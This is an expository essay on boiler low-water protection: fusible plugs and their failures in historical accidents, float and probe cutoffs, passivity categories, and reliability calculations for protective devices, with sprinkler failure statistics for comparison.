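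In Farm Collector, Babcock described removing the plugs from three of his own old boilers. One was bright metal throughout. Another, from a 1911 traction engine, contained a mixture of lead and tin, possibly solder. He paid a metallurgical laboratory to melt it, but part of the filling crumbled to powder and a shiny piece remained unchanged in a red-hot crucible. The third boiler had an ordinary cast-iron pipe plug instead of a fusible plug, and cast iron melts at about 2,200 °F.

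Three boilers are too few to say how common this is, and Babcock also found good plugs. One that had spent 18 months in an engine melted almost as soon as he put a torch to it. He also heard of four traction engines whose plugs had melted when they should have, with no damage or injuries. He suggests that owners test each old plug with a torch after replacing it. The test reveals a bad plug only after it has been in service, but owners who recorded the results would eventually learn whether they were replacing plugs often enough.

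### Trips that nobody acted on

A plug can also melt on time but fail to protect the crew because they don't notice it. In 1948, the crew of the locomotive *Princess Alexandra* missed their melted plug, and the firebox failure that followed killed the driver and seriously injured the fireman, according to Hansard (1948), the record of British parliamentary debates.

On 25 May 2009, a plug melted on an engine on the East Lancashire Railway, a heritage line in the north of England, after the injectors gave trouble and the water ran low. The crew got the injectors working again and carried on, and nobody noticed the melted plug until the engine was back in its shed at the end of the day. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Boiler incident on the Kirklees Light Railway* (2012) describes the case, but is mainly about another incident, in which the crew probably heard the plug trip but did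 not understand what had happened.

On 3 July 2011, a volunteer was driving a train alone up a miniature line in Yorkshire, on his second shift since qualifying on steam. He was worried about the fire and let the water fall to the bottom of the gauge glass. He stopped and telephoned the officer in charge of the railway, and during the call he put more coal on the fire. Witnesses remembered a high-pitched whistling, which was probably steam escaping through the melted plug. By the time the officer arrived on another engine, the paint on the boiler was blistering. He opened the drain on the gauge glass and only steam came out. Three men then dropped the fire by levering up the grate and raking the burning coal onto the track.

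The firebox was badly damaged but did not burst, and nobody was hurt. The pressure had fallen to about 100 psi from its usual 160 to 170. The open plug may have helped lower it, since the engine was small and standing still. The investigators also thought the plug might have been leaking before it melted, which would have contributed to the shortage of water. They put the main blame on the railway's lack of a written syllabus for training drivers or any procedure for boiler emergencies, and on the driver not knowing how urgent it was to get rid of the fire.

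The investigators say the right response to a melted plug is to drop the fire. British engineers settled on different advice after 1907, which was to add water. Adding water is less dangerous than the Franklin Institute believed, and Thomas Redmond, who investigated the explosion of the steamer *Redstone* on the Ohio River, had rejected the Institute's theory as early as 1852. But it can still be a poor plan. Water often runs low because the feed has failed or the crew has misread the level, and in either case the crew may not be able to refill the boiler in time. Dropping the fire works whatever state the feed is in.

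After the incident, the Kirklees railway told its drivers to drop the fire as soon as the water went out of sight in the glass. On that engine, there would still be about 50 mm of water above the firebox, so a driver who follows the rule acts before the plug melts. The rule helps only if the glass shows the level correctly, and the plug is there in case it doesn't. In almost all the British cases that the investigators knew of, the crew noticed the melted plug and promptly dropped the fire.

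### Do plugs make crews careless?

The US Navy did not use fusible plugs in 1915. According to Burgess and Merica, it disliked all safety devices because it thought they encouraged negligence, and many railroad managers seemed to agree. Such resistance was already old. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes the controversy over a safety guard that the Treasury Department introduced on steamboats after an 1852 safety law.

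The Navy's argument is reasonable in principle, because people do sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But the effect would have to be very large for plugs to do more harm than good. If one plug in ten doesn't work and crews act on every trip, plugs would have to make low water ten times as common before they caused more accidents than they prevented. If crews missed half of the trips, a little less than a doubling would be enough, so the argument depends heavily on how well crews respond.

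A plug is also an odd thing to become complacent about, because a driver gains nothing by relying on it. It disables the engine instead of topping up the boiler or quietly correcting a mistake. This often happens in front of passengers, and the driver then has to explain it.

The individual accidents do not support the Navy's view either. The crew at Gettysburg had no plug and still let the water run low. The Kirklees driver had one, but he seems to have been distracted by the fire, and a driver who does not react to the whistle of a melted plug was probably not relying on it. Settling the question would take a comparison of low-water incidents on similar railways with and without plugs, which none of these investigators made.

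The Navy's policy may also have had little downside. By 1915 its newer ships mostly had water-tube boilers, in which the water runs through tubes and the fire is outside them. The Steamboat Inspection Service did not require plugs in these boilers even on merchant ships.

British officials took the opposite view during the Second World War. After an American-built locomotive exploded at Honeybourne, the inspecting officer recommended in January 1944 fitting an improved type of plug to engines of this kind. The new plugs arrived slowly, and Hansard's *Locomotive boiler explosions* (1945) records that an engine without them exploded at Sudbury Hill that August, killing the driver and fireman. The minister told Parliament that the primary cause was the driver's failure to keep enough water in the boiler. That finding did not weaken the case for better plugs, because a plug is needed only after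 somebody has made that mistake.

There is better evidence for a different kind of negligence, in which people fit a plug and then assume that it works. The plug on the *Jefferson* looked sound, and Burgess and Merica warned that such a plug increased the danger to anyone who relied on it. The remedy is to replace plugs often enough, which most of the inspection rules now try to ensure.

### Inspection rules today

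Federal rules do not require steam locomotives in the United States to have fusible plugs, but a railroad that uses them must remove them regularly and clean off the scale. The interval was one month when the NTSB quoted the rule in 1996. The Federal Railroad Administration has since rewritten its steam regulations, which now require removal at every boiler wash and at least once every 31 days of service. Cleaning removes scale that could block the plug and lets someone inspect both ends of the filling, but not its interior.

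ASME recommends replacing the plug every year. Its plug specifications have always been in an appendix that is mandatory only when another rule refers to it, and in 2002 it told Babcock that manufacturers needed no accreditation to stamp its name on a plug. ASME is much stricter about safety valves, as Babcock points out in Farm Collector. A valve maker must pass regular inspections of its works and submit a group of valves, usually nine, for flow tests before it can use the stamp. The US Coast Guard, which took over the inspection of merchant ships, also dropped its own plug requirements in 2002. It began accepting any plug with an ASME stamp and let old plugs stay in service as long as the inspector thought they looked satisfactory. This was a step backwards, given what the Bureau had found inside plugs that looked satisfactory.

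British practice relies more on frequent examination. The national rail regulator's 2007 guidance calls for inspecting new plugs after 15 to 30 working days, depending on the water and how hard the engine works, and at least once every six months. British locomotive plugs usually have lead cores, and workshops refill them. The Heritage Railway Association's *Fusible Plugs*, reissued in January 2026, includes a method for filling new and used casings with lead. ASME has prohibited refilling used casings since at least 1943, according to Farm Collector's *Fusible plug safety tips*. Refilling can work, but it requires railway workshops to do a job that many specialist foundries were still getting wrong in 1920.

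## Float and probe cutoffs, and what makes a device passive

A fusible plug protects a boiler only if somebody is close enough to notice the steam and deal with the fire. Many boilers now run with nobody in the building. In *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. On a boiler that burns oil or gas, a device called a low-water cutoff can put out the fire without anyone's help by closing a valve in the fuel line. Float-type cutoffs have been on sale since the 1920s, according to a presentation by the Nebraska Department of Labor.

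### Sensing the level

A float cutoff usually has a small chamber beside the boiler, connected to it at top and bottom. A hollow float rides on the water in the chamber. If the level drops too far, a linkage attached to the float opens an electrical switch, which stops the burner.

A probe cutoff detects water electrically instead of with a float. It works because water conducts electricity much better than steam, as Burch, Dyer and Maples (2024) explain in *VHA Boiler and Associated Plant Safety Device Testing Manual*, a guide for American veterans' hospitals. An insulated metal rod with a bare tip hangs down to the lowest permitted water level. While the tip is under water, a small current flows from it through the water to another electrode or to the surrounding metal. When the water drops below the tip, the current almost stops, and a relay cuts off the burner. Oldfield (1999) explains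 in *Low Water Cut-Off Technology* that direct current coats the tip with scale fairly quickly, while alternating current causes much less scale.

### Wiring that stops the fuel

A spring closes the fuel valve on an automatic burner unless electric current holds it open. That current passes through a chain of switches, including one for each low-water cutoff. If any switch opens, the current stops and the valve closes. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip wiring. A power cut or a broken wire also closes the valve, so many faults stop the boiler instead of going unnoticed.

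The opposite design uses a switch that closes to send a shutdown signal. Oldfield points out that a disconnected wire or a scrap of insulation in a terminal could block the signal, and nothing would look wrong until the water ran low. Burch and colleagues rule this design out by requiring every safety switch to open when it trips. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Low Water Protection for Boilers* (2020), an insurer's guideline, likewise calls for all boiler safety controls to shut the boiler down when they lose electric power or compressed air.

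De-energise-to-trip wiring doesn't cover every fault. If the two wires leading to a switch touch each other, current bypasses the switch and the burner keeps running even when the float opens the switch. AXA XL Risk Consulting also advises against circuits that use the boiler's metal as the return path, because a single insulation failure can then disable the protection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) calls a device fail-safe only with respect to a particular failure, and only if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. A low-water cutoff is fail-safe with respect to a broken wire but not a short circuit or a stuck float. Even safe failures disrupt operation, since every loose connection causes a spurious trip.

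### Why stop the fuel?

Stopping the fuel removes the cause of the danger. The plate stops heating up, and the boiler soon stops making steam. The steam from a single blown plug, by contrast, barely affects a fire that is burning hard, and it uses up water the boiler needs.

A cutoff also acts sooner than a plug. Burch and colleagues require it to trip while water is still clearly visible in the sight glass. On a hard-working locomotive, a cutoff set at the bottom of the glass would trip about two minutes before the water uncovered the plug. AXA XL Risk Consulting warns that a large water-tube boiler at full load can empty its steam drum in less than a minute if the feedwater stops. A crew couldn't be expected to hear a plug, work out what had happened and put out the fire in that time.

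After a shutoff, a leaking valve can fill the furnace with gas that explodes at the next start. The fuel line that Burch and colleagues describe therefore has two shutoff valves, one after the other, with a vent between them. When the valves close, the vent opens and lets any gas trapped between them escape outdoors.

A coal fire is harder to stop than a gas one. Closing a valve cuts off the fuel to a gas boiler, but coal already on the grate keeps burning. At Kirklees, it took three men with rakes to stop the fire. This difficulty is one reason fusible plugs lasted so long on coal-fired locomotives. For coal-fired boilers, AXA XL Risk Consulting recommends that the cutoff close the dampers that supply air to the fire. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), a British industry guide, tells designers to make sure the boiler can absorb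 the remaining heat. It also tells them to consider the boiler's sinking time, which is how long the water takes to fall from the lowest permitted level to the top of the heated surfaces.

### Two cutoffs and a manual reset

The main American standard for smaller boilers is ASME's *Controls and Safety Devices for Automatically Fired Boilers* (2024), known as CSD-1. It covers boilers fired by gas, oil or electricity with a heat input below 12.5 million British thermal units an hour. A boiler at that limit can make very roughly 10,000 pounds of steam an hour, a third of what Goss's boilers made. According to Burnham Commercial's summary, *CSD-1 Controls* (2015), the standard requires steam boilers to have two low-water cutoffs, each with its own pipe connection to the boiler. The lower one must have a manual reset.

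The rules still vary by location. By late 2014, 32 American states had adopted at least part of CSD-1, according to *The National Board Violation Tracking Report*, an article in the trade magazine Engineered Systems. Another ASME code, for heating boilers, required only one cutoff and no manual reset. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Automatic low-water fuel cutoff and/or water-feeding device* requires two cutoffs on every unattended, automatically fired steam boiler except those in the smallest class.

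The British guidance also calls for two low-water devices that are mechanically and electrically independent. They must be tested at least weekly unless a risk assessment supports a different interval. With enough extra monitoring, an operator may leave a boiler unattended for up to 72 hours, but the boiler must then shut itself down if it loses contact with the monitoring station. The Combustion Engineering Association describes this degree of automation as extremely rare, partly because of its cost.

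With a manual reset, a boiler that has tripped can't restart until a person resets it. Without one, a boiler with a leak could keep refilling, relighting and running low on water all night. Under the British guidance, the person who answers an alarm may just need to press a red button and call the boiler operator, but only a competent operator standing at the boiler may restart it after a lockout.

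The codes differ on how separate protection must be from control. The British guidance lets the probe that controls the water level also serve as a cutoff if it meets the relevant standard. According to Burnham Commercial's summary, CSD-1 allows one of the two cutoffs to share a unit with the water feeder. Burch and colleagues are stricter and prohibit any signal used for control from also serving as an input to a safety system.

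Oldfield's account of a stuck float supports their caution. If the same float operates both the feed pump and the cutoff, the pump can stop adding water while the cutoff fails to respond to the falling level, so one fault creates the danger and disables the protection against it. Allowing a shared upper cutoff is defensible if the lower one does nothing else, which is what AXA XL Risk Consulting recommends. *Control of power boilers*, in the magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, adds that safety trips must work whether the boiler is under automatic or manual control. A cutoff beneath a learned controller would need the same independence.

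### Sludge, stuck floats and jumper wires

AXA XL Risk Consulting says that running a boiler without enough water is the greatest single cause of accidental boiler damage, and Burch and colleagues attribute about half of all boiler incidents to low water. Neither source gives data for its claim. AXA XL sees no technological reason for so many incidents and blames poor maintenance.

Boiler water leaves scale and sediment on the parts it touches. In a float chamber, scale narrows the gap around the float until it sticks in the raised position. On a probe, scale can form a conducting bridge that gives the same signal as water. Sediment can also plug the pipes to the chamber and trap water inside, so the float stays up while the boiler runs dry. The water glass on locomotive 1278 failed in almost the same way.

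Some failures are safe at first. A leaking float fills with water, sinks and trips the burner. But Oldfield says that operators sometimes respond by bypassing the switch, and that this causes many low-water conditions. A bypass needs only a jumper, a short piece of wire across the switch terminals, which someone can fit while the boiler is running.

Testing the lower cutoff sometimes requires a bypass too, because the upper one would otherwise stop the burner before the water fell that far. Burch and colleagues allow only a spring-loaded switch that an operator has to hold by hand. When testing other devices requires loose jumpers, they tell testers to carry a fixed number and count them afterwards.

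Having two cutoffs helps only if the same fault is unlikely to disable both. If each were out of order one day in a hundred and their faults were unrelated, both would be out of order one day in 10,000. The veterans' hospitals try to make shared faults less likely by fitting one float and one probe, with separate pipes. This protects against a blockage in one pipe or a design flaw in one type of device, but not against dirty water throughout the boiler.

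Engineered Systems describes a heating boiler that ran for 20 years without trouble until its owner sold the business. The new owner kept adding treatment chemicals but never flushed the boiler or the cutoff. Within three months of an internal inspection, the boiler overheated and failed, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage but no deaths. Neither cutoff had worked. Hard deposits had covered the float chamber and the probe and completely filled the one-inch pipe to the float.

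The same article reports that in 2013 American and Canadian inspectors recorded 3,104 violations involving low-water cutoffs or the flow sensors that replace them on some boilers. In 92 percent of these, the device was missing, out of order or without a manual reset. The figures show that neglect was common, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of boilers inspected.

### Testing a cutoff

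The quickest test is to open a drain under the float chamber while the burner is running. The chamber empties, the burner should stop, and the rush of water flushes out loose sediment. But the rush can also dislodge a float that would stick if the water fell slowly. Wohlfarth, a boiler technician, wrote on a heating forum about finding this fault. There was enough scale to hold the float up in normal running but not during the quick test.

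A slow-drain test is more realistic. The operator shuts off the feedwater and lets the boiler steam until the water level falls far enough to trip the cutoff. Burch and colleagues limit the fall to an inch a minute. AXA XL Risk Consulting recommends the quick test every day or every shift for boilers that supply industrial processes, and the slow test every three months. Someone has to watch the boiler throughout a slow test because the test deliberately creates the condition the cutoff is meant to prevent.

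A cutoff that can be tested regularly has a large advantage over a fusible plug. If a hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time, a weekly test finds it after three and a half days on average, while a faulty plug that is replaced yearly stays in service for an average of six months. This assumes that the test can reveal the fault and that somebody runs it every week.

Some cutoffs also test themselves. Oldfield, who worked for a manufacturer of level controls, reported in 1999 that more than 30,000 boilers in Europe had them. A second circuit in the probe checks the measuring circuit for problems such as scale, and electronic pulses check the wiring for damage. These tests should catch some faults that de-energise-to-trip wiring misses, though they add electronics.

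### The four categories of passivity

A fusible plug is a passive device, because it works without outside power, a signal or anyone's decision. Whether a low-water cutoff is passive is less obvious. The IAEA's 1991 document was an attempt to settle such questions for nuclear plants, where designers were using "passive" in inconsistent ways. It asks where a device gets its trigger, the power to change state and the means to keep working afterwards. The more of these the device supplies for itself, the more passive it is. The four categories also fit equipment outside nuclear plants:

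| Category | What it allows | Nuclear example | Devices from elsewhere in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No signal, outside power, moving parts or moving fluid | Metal cladding around the fuel | None discussed here |
| B | Moving fluid | Cooling by natural circulation | Solid fusible plug, freeze plug |
| C | Moving mechanical parts, with or without moving fluid | Spring-loaded relief valve | Drop plug, fusible link |
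| D | A signal that starts an otherwise passive action | Control rods that fall when a fail-safe circuit releases them | Float cutoff with its fuel valve |

The solid plug belongs in category B if its core melts completely, because then only liquid metal, water and steam move. But boiler pressure can push the core out while part of it is still solid, which makes the plug a borderline case. A partly melted core behaves rather like a rupture disk, a thin sheet that bursts under pressure, and the IAEA puts systems triggered by rupture disks in category C. The drop plug is clearly in C because its brass centre has to fall out.

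The fusible link in many fire sprinklers is also passive. The link is two metal strips joined by solder with a low melting point. Heat from a fire softens the solder, the strips separate, and water pressure pushes the cap off the outlet. The link needs no outside power, but the sprinkler system as a whole may not be passive, because its water may come from an electric pump rather than an elevated tank that works by gravity.

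A freeze plug applies the same idea to a molten-salt reactor, in which the nuclear fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. Frozen salt blocks a drain pipe at the bottom of the reactor, and a fan or a stream of cold gas keeps it solid. If the salt gets too hot or the cooling loses power, the plug melts and gravity drains the fuel into tanks whose shape stops the chain reaction. This is category B, though the plug needs power to stay shut during normal operation. Losing that power leads to the safe state, as with de-energise-to-trip wiring. However, a power cut can empty a reactor that is working normally, and the plug takes time to melt.

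A float cutoff is harder to classify. The IAEA lists level-operated trip mechanisms in category C, and a float that closed a fuel valve directly through a lever would fit there. On a boiler, though, the float opens a switch, and the loss of current releases a valve elsewhere. Category D fits this arrangement best because it requires the energy for the safety action to come from a store, such as a battery, a raised weight or, in this case, the valve's spring. A probe fits less clearly because its sensing circuit usually runs on mains power. It comes close to category D if losing that power trips the burner. Otherwise it is an active device.

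The IAEA says that passivity is not the same as reliability, so a lower category doesn't mean a worse device. Some of its experts had been reluctant to classify check valves, which let fluid flow only one way, as passive because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to classify devices by how they work and to judge their reliability separately. The plug on the *Jefferson* supports that decision, since it was highly passive and didn't work.

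### What changes between the plug and the cutoff

Replacing a solid plug with a drop plug has little downside. The drop plug has one more part, but it opens fully and, like the solid plug, responds to the temperature of the plate.

Replacing a plug with a float cutoff is a much bigger change. The float trips before the plate is in danger, stops the fire without a crew, and can go back into service the same day. But it responds to the water level in a side chamber, not the plate's temperature. The chamber's pipes can clog, and thick scale can make the plate overheat even at a normal water level. A float won't respond to this overheating, but a plug in the overheated part of the plate might. Shutdown also depends on more parts, since a linkage, a switch, wiring and a fuel valve all have to work. Changing from a float to a probe removes the linkage but adds electronics.

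For an oil or gas boiler that somebody tests regularly, the cutoff is still clearly the better choice, because it stops the fire and its owner can test it without destroying it. Neglect weakens the case, as the heating boiler with two failed cutoffs shows, but neglected plugs fail too. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping a plug as a backup where the boiler's design allows it, since the plug would not depend on the cutoffs' pipes, wiring or fuel valve, although bad water could still damage all three devices.

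## How much risk a last-resort cutoff removes

Engineers call each occasion when a protective device is needed, such as when a boiler's water runs low, a demand. They rate a plug or cutoff by its probability of failure on demand. A device rated at 0.05 fails on one demand in twenty, so it removes 95 percent of the risk.

### Hidden faults and the time between tests

For a device that sits idle, the probability of failure on demand is the share of time it spends broken without anyone knowing. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a device with a probability of 0.0027. Over five years, it would be out of action for about 118 hours in total.

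Suppose that hidden dangerous faults appear at a constant rate *λ* per year, and that a proof test every *T* years finds and repairs them. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device is faulty is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to about *λT* just before the next, so its average is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested yearly. Its average probability of failure is about 0.009. An owner of 25 such components would find a fault about every second year, but an owner of one would typically run about 56 yearly tests before finding a fault, and could easily mistake the test for a waste of time.

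IEC 61508, the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, explains that a higher level calls for more reliable hardware and also for stricter engineering and maintenance. For devices that face no more than one demand a year, the bands are:

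| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A fusible plug has no electrical parts, so the standard does not apply to it, but the bands are still a convenient yardstick.

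### What the plug samples can support

For a plug, replacement takes the place of the proof test, so *T* is the time between replacements. If 10 percent of plugs have failed by the end of a year in service, *λT* is about 0.1 and the average probability of failure is 0.05. But if 10 percent of the plugs in boilers at a random moment have failed, that figure is already the average, so the probability is 0.10 without halving, at the edge of the lowest band.

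The two Bureau of Standards studies differ in this respect. The 1930 finding was about plugs then in service, which suggests 0.10. The 1915 sample was of plugs that inspectors had removed, so its 7 percent is closer to an end-of-service figure and suggests about 0.035. Because that sample was small, sampling error alone gives a range of 0.015 to 0.07.

Halving also assumes that plugs fail at a steady rate, and they probably don't. Oxide takes time to spread through the tin, so most failures should come late in a plug's life. If the failed share grew with the square of time, the average would be a third of the final share instead of half, or 0.033 for plugs that end the year 10 percent failed. A hole filled with cast iron raises the average, because it gives no protection from the start. The evidence supports only a rough range of 0.02 to 0.10.

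Calculations for modern equipment can look more exact, but they cover fewer kinds of failure. According to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), the figure required by IEC 61508 measures random hardware failures. It excludes failures caused by a foundry buying tin that contains zinc or a fireman applying plaster to a plug, both of which were included in the plug samples.

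Under the formula, testing a device more often lowers its average probability of failure. If a float cutoff has the same fault rate as the plug, 0.1 a year, but is tested weekly instead of replaced yearly, that probability is about 0.001 rather than 0.05. This assumes each test finds every fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a Norwegian method that adds a separate term for faults no test reveals, such as a fire detector in the wrong place. If the weekly test missed one fault in ten, and only a yearly overhaul caught those, the cutoff's average probability of failure would rise to about 0.006. Nearly all of that comes from the missed faults, so a test that finds more faults would help far more than testing more often.

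Time when the cutoff is known to be out of action also adds risk if the boiler keeps running. A jumper wire left across the cutoff for one day a year adds 0.003 to the probability that it won't work when needed, three times as much as hidden faults add under perfect weekly testing. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, the owner of a pair of devices disconnects both for a month whenever one needs repair and keeps the plant running. The unprotected months contribute 57 times as much as the hidden faults. Stopping the plant during repairs would remove that contribution.

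Finally, every part of the shutdown path has to work, and when the parts are reliable, their probabilities of failure roughly add up. On an automatic boiler, the parts are the sensor, the logic and the fuel valve. A fusible plug does only the sensor's job and relies on the crew for the other two. If crews failed to respond to one trip in ten, a plug with a 0.05 probability of failure would give protection with a probability of failure of about 0.15, which is worse than the lowest band allows. The plug studies did not measure how often crews respond, so their results cover only part of the shutdown path.

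### Two devices and the faults they share

Plant designers often estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts the trouble by each protection layer's probability of failure. If a boiler runs short of water once in ten years, its cutoff fails on one demand in 100, and a plug behind the cutoff fails on one in 20, the boiler should overheat unprotected once in 20,000 years. Jahanian points out that this multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of whatever started the trouble. An estimate in the tens of thousands of years depends far more on that condition than on the individual figures.

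Suppose two identical devices can each stop the boiler and are proof-tested on the same day. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are faulty at time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3. This is slightly higher than the square of the single-device figure, because each device's chance of being faulty peaks at the same time, just before the test.

Now let *β* be the share of faults that come from a common cause and disable both devices together. The pair behaves as if it had one extra component, with a fault rate of *βλ*, whose failure defeats the whole arrangement:

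probability of failure ≈ (*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2

For *λT* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.1, unrelated faults contribute 0.0033 and shared faults 0.0050, or about 0.008 in total. Strictly, unrelated faults occur at a rate of (1 − *β*)*λ*, but engineers often drop the factor 1 − *β* because it is close to 1, and including it here still gives about 0.008. A single device gives 0.05, so adding a second makes the protection six times better. Without common causes, the improvement would be fifteenfold.

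More frequent testing reduces the risk from unrelated failures much faster than the risk from common causes. At *λT* = 0.01, common causes make up 94 percent of the total. In this model, adding devices cannot bring the total below *βλT*/2. The Norwegian method is less pessimistic and halves the common-cause term when a third device is added, on the reasoning that some common causes disable only two of the three. Under either method, once a boiler has two cutoffs, its owner usually gains most by lowering *β*, which is what fitting one float and one probe on separate pipes is meant to do.

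### Shared neglect at Gettysburg

On locomotive 1278, the engine that failed near Gettysburg in 1995, scale had clogged the water glass and two of the three gauge cocks, although US rules treated the two kinds of gauge as independent. The neglect went back to the engineer, who had signed the federal forms certifying the monthly cleaning but admitted to the NTSB that he did not follow the requirement. The first fireman, describing how he washed out the boiler, mentioned opening four of its 29 washout plugs. The engineer had trained both firemen and knew no better than they did how to test the glass, although his father, who owned the railroad, knew how.

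Even clean gauge cocks can give a false reading. After several boilers exploded on locomotives that had only gauge cocks, federal inspectors ran tests in 1919 and found that boiling water surges upwards at the back of the firebox, where the cocks are, so water can run from them while the crown sheet is nearly bare. The remedy was a water column, a small cylinder that calms the water and carries both the glass and the cocks. It corrects the false reading but makes every gauge mounted on it depend on the same connections to the boiler.

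In its *Safety Recommendation* to the federal railroad regulator, the NTSB asked for a water column or a second glass on every steam locomotive, in addition to the existing gauges. It conceded that poor maintenance could eventually plug every device, but thought the chance of all of them being plugged at once was "remote". That would be right for unrelated faults, but if a locomotive's owner doesn't clean the passages, a second glass would clog with scale along with the first. The board's other recommendations, on water treatment and on instructions for washing boilers and testing glasses, seem more likely to help because they address the common cause.

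A fusible plug would have shared fewer faults with the gauges, since it responds to heat and does not need a clear pipe. But it would not have been fully independent, because the engineer who signed for cleaning he had not done would have been responsible for cleaning the plug each month.

The arrangement of the stays did help, because it released the overheated plate in stages. The plate bulged over an area of about 60 stays and tore for six inches, but the boiler stayed on its frame. The NTSB thought the design may well have prevented a far more violent failure and asked the regulator to look into requiring it. Jahanian would call this mitigation, because it made the accident less severe without making it less likely. The stays needed no test and no one could have switched them off, but the three men in the cab were still seriously burned.

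### Rare and frequent demands

How often demands occur depends on how people run the plant, and the probability of failure on demand doesn't measure this. The engineer of locomotive 1278 deliberately kept the water glass a third to half full, partly because he thought the engine steamed better that way. Each interruption of the water feed therefore brought the boiler closer to needing protection than it would have with a fuller glass.

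When demands are rare, the number of accidents per year is the demand rate *D* multiplied by the probability of failure, or *DλT*/2. The accident rate cannot keep growing with *D*, because a single device can't fail more often than faults appear in it. When demands are frequent, one arrives soon after each fault, and the accident rate levels off at the fault rate, *λ*.

A short calculation connects the two cases. If a fault appears when there is still a time *u* to go before the next test, the chance of a demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*Du*). Averaging over all values of *u* from 0 to *T* gives

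accidents per year ≈ *λ*[1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)]

For a device with *λ* = 0.1 a year and a yearly test, the results are:

| Demands | Demand rate × 0.05 | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One a year | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| Ten a year | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| One a week | 2.6 | 0.098 |

Multiplying works well in the first row but gives an absurd result in the last, where it predicts 2.6 accidents a year from a device that breaks once in ten years. Although the accident rate levels off as demands become more frequent, weekly demands still cause about twenty times as many accidents as one demand in ten years. At weekly demands, yearly testing achieves almost nothing, because an accident will normally reveal the fault before the test does.

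IEC 61508 treats demands as frequent if they come more than once a year, and then rates a device by its dangerous failures per hour. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* shows that this rate is about *λ* for a single device. The device in the table has about 1.1 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. That puts it in the lowest band for rare demands but just outside the lowest band for frequent ones, which requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. Frequent demands also leave little time for repairs. If a repair takes 24 hours and demands come weekly, there is about a 14 percent chance of a demand during the repair.

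*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that if a protection system is to face no more than one demand a year, the plant and its ordinary controller together must not fail dangerously more than once a year. Anyone who quotes a probability of failure on demand is therefore also making a claim about the controller, and has to revisit that claim if a new controller takes the plant to its limits more often.

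### The cost of stopping for nothing

In 1831 the boiler of the *Best Friend of Charleston* exploded. According to the NTSB, it was the first locomotive boiler explosion in the United States, and it happened because a man annoyed by the hissing of the safety valve had sat on it. The valve was working properly, but people disable safety devices that annoy them. Spurious trips of a cutoff therefore do more harm than the lost running time, because they give people a reason to disable it.

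Lost time alone can justify going without protection, but it rarely does. Suppose that an explosion costs as much as 1,000 spurious trips, and that once in 20 years the water runs low enough to destroy an unprotected boiler. A plug that works 95 percent of the time pays for itself as long as it causes fewer than about 47 spurious trips a year, which any plug should manage. If crews are so good that the water runs that low only once in 2,000 years, the limit drops to about one spurious trip every two years. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a well-run railroad could reasonably have objected to plugs. The calculation also ignores that spurious trips cost the railroad money, while the people hurt in locomotive boiler explosions were nearly always the crew.

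With more than one device, a designer can trade protection against spurious trips by choosing how many must agree before the plant stops. exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, from a safety consultancy, gives the formula for requiring two devices to agree, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the one for two out of three. For *λT* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.1 the choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Does one false signal stop the plant? |
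|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.05 | Yes |
| Two devices, either can trip | 0.008 | Yes |
| Two devices, both must agree | 0.095 | No |
| Three devices, any two must agree | 0.013 | No |

Two devices that must agree protect the plant only about half as well as one device, since a fault in either can block the trip. Two devices that can each trip the plant give the best protection in the table, but they produce roughly twice as many spurious trips as one. Requiring two out of three devices to agree is a good compromise where the plant can afford a third. For low-water cutoffs, the boiler codes use the arrangement in which either device can trip the boiler, which makes sense for equipment that can be back in service within the hour.

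### Sprinklers, and who turns them off

There are far better statistics on fire sprinklers than on fusible plugs. Many sprinklers work in a similar way, with solder that melts in the heat, and fire departments record thousands of fires every year in which sprinklers are needed. *NFPA sprinkler statistics* (Bieber) summarises an April 2024 report by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body. From 2017 to 2021, fire departments attended about 53,000 fires a year in buildings with sprinklers. The sprinklers operated in 92 percent of the fires large enough to set them off. They were effective in 97 percent of the fires in which they operated, or 89 percent overall. The NFPA Journal (2022) gave similar figures of 92, 96 and 88 percent for 2015 to 2019.

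Sprinklers therefore failed to operate on 8 percent of demands, which is within the range for fusible plugs, but for different reasons:

| Reason the sprinklers did not operate | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System turned off | 61% |
| Manual intervention | 15% |
| Damaged components | 9% |
| Lack of maintenance | 9% |
| Wrong type of system for the fire | 6% |

In Bieber's figures, people had shut off or interfered with three quarters of the sprinkler systems that failed. If nobody had turned a system off, the failure rate would have been about 3 percent instead of 8. Better solder or pipes could not have made nearly as much difference, because damaged parts caused failures in less than 1 percent of all demands. People usually turn a system off by closing the water supply valve, but the figures don't count closed valves separately, and nobody recorded why the systems were off.

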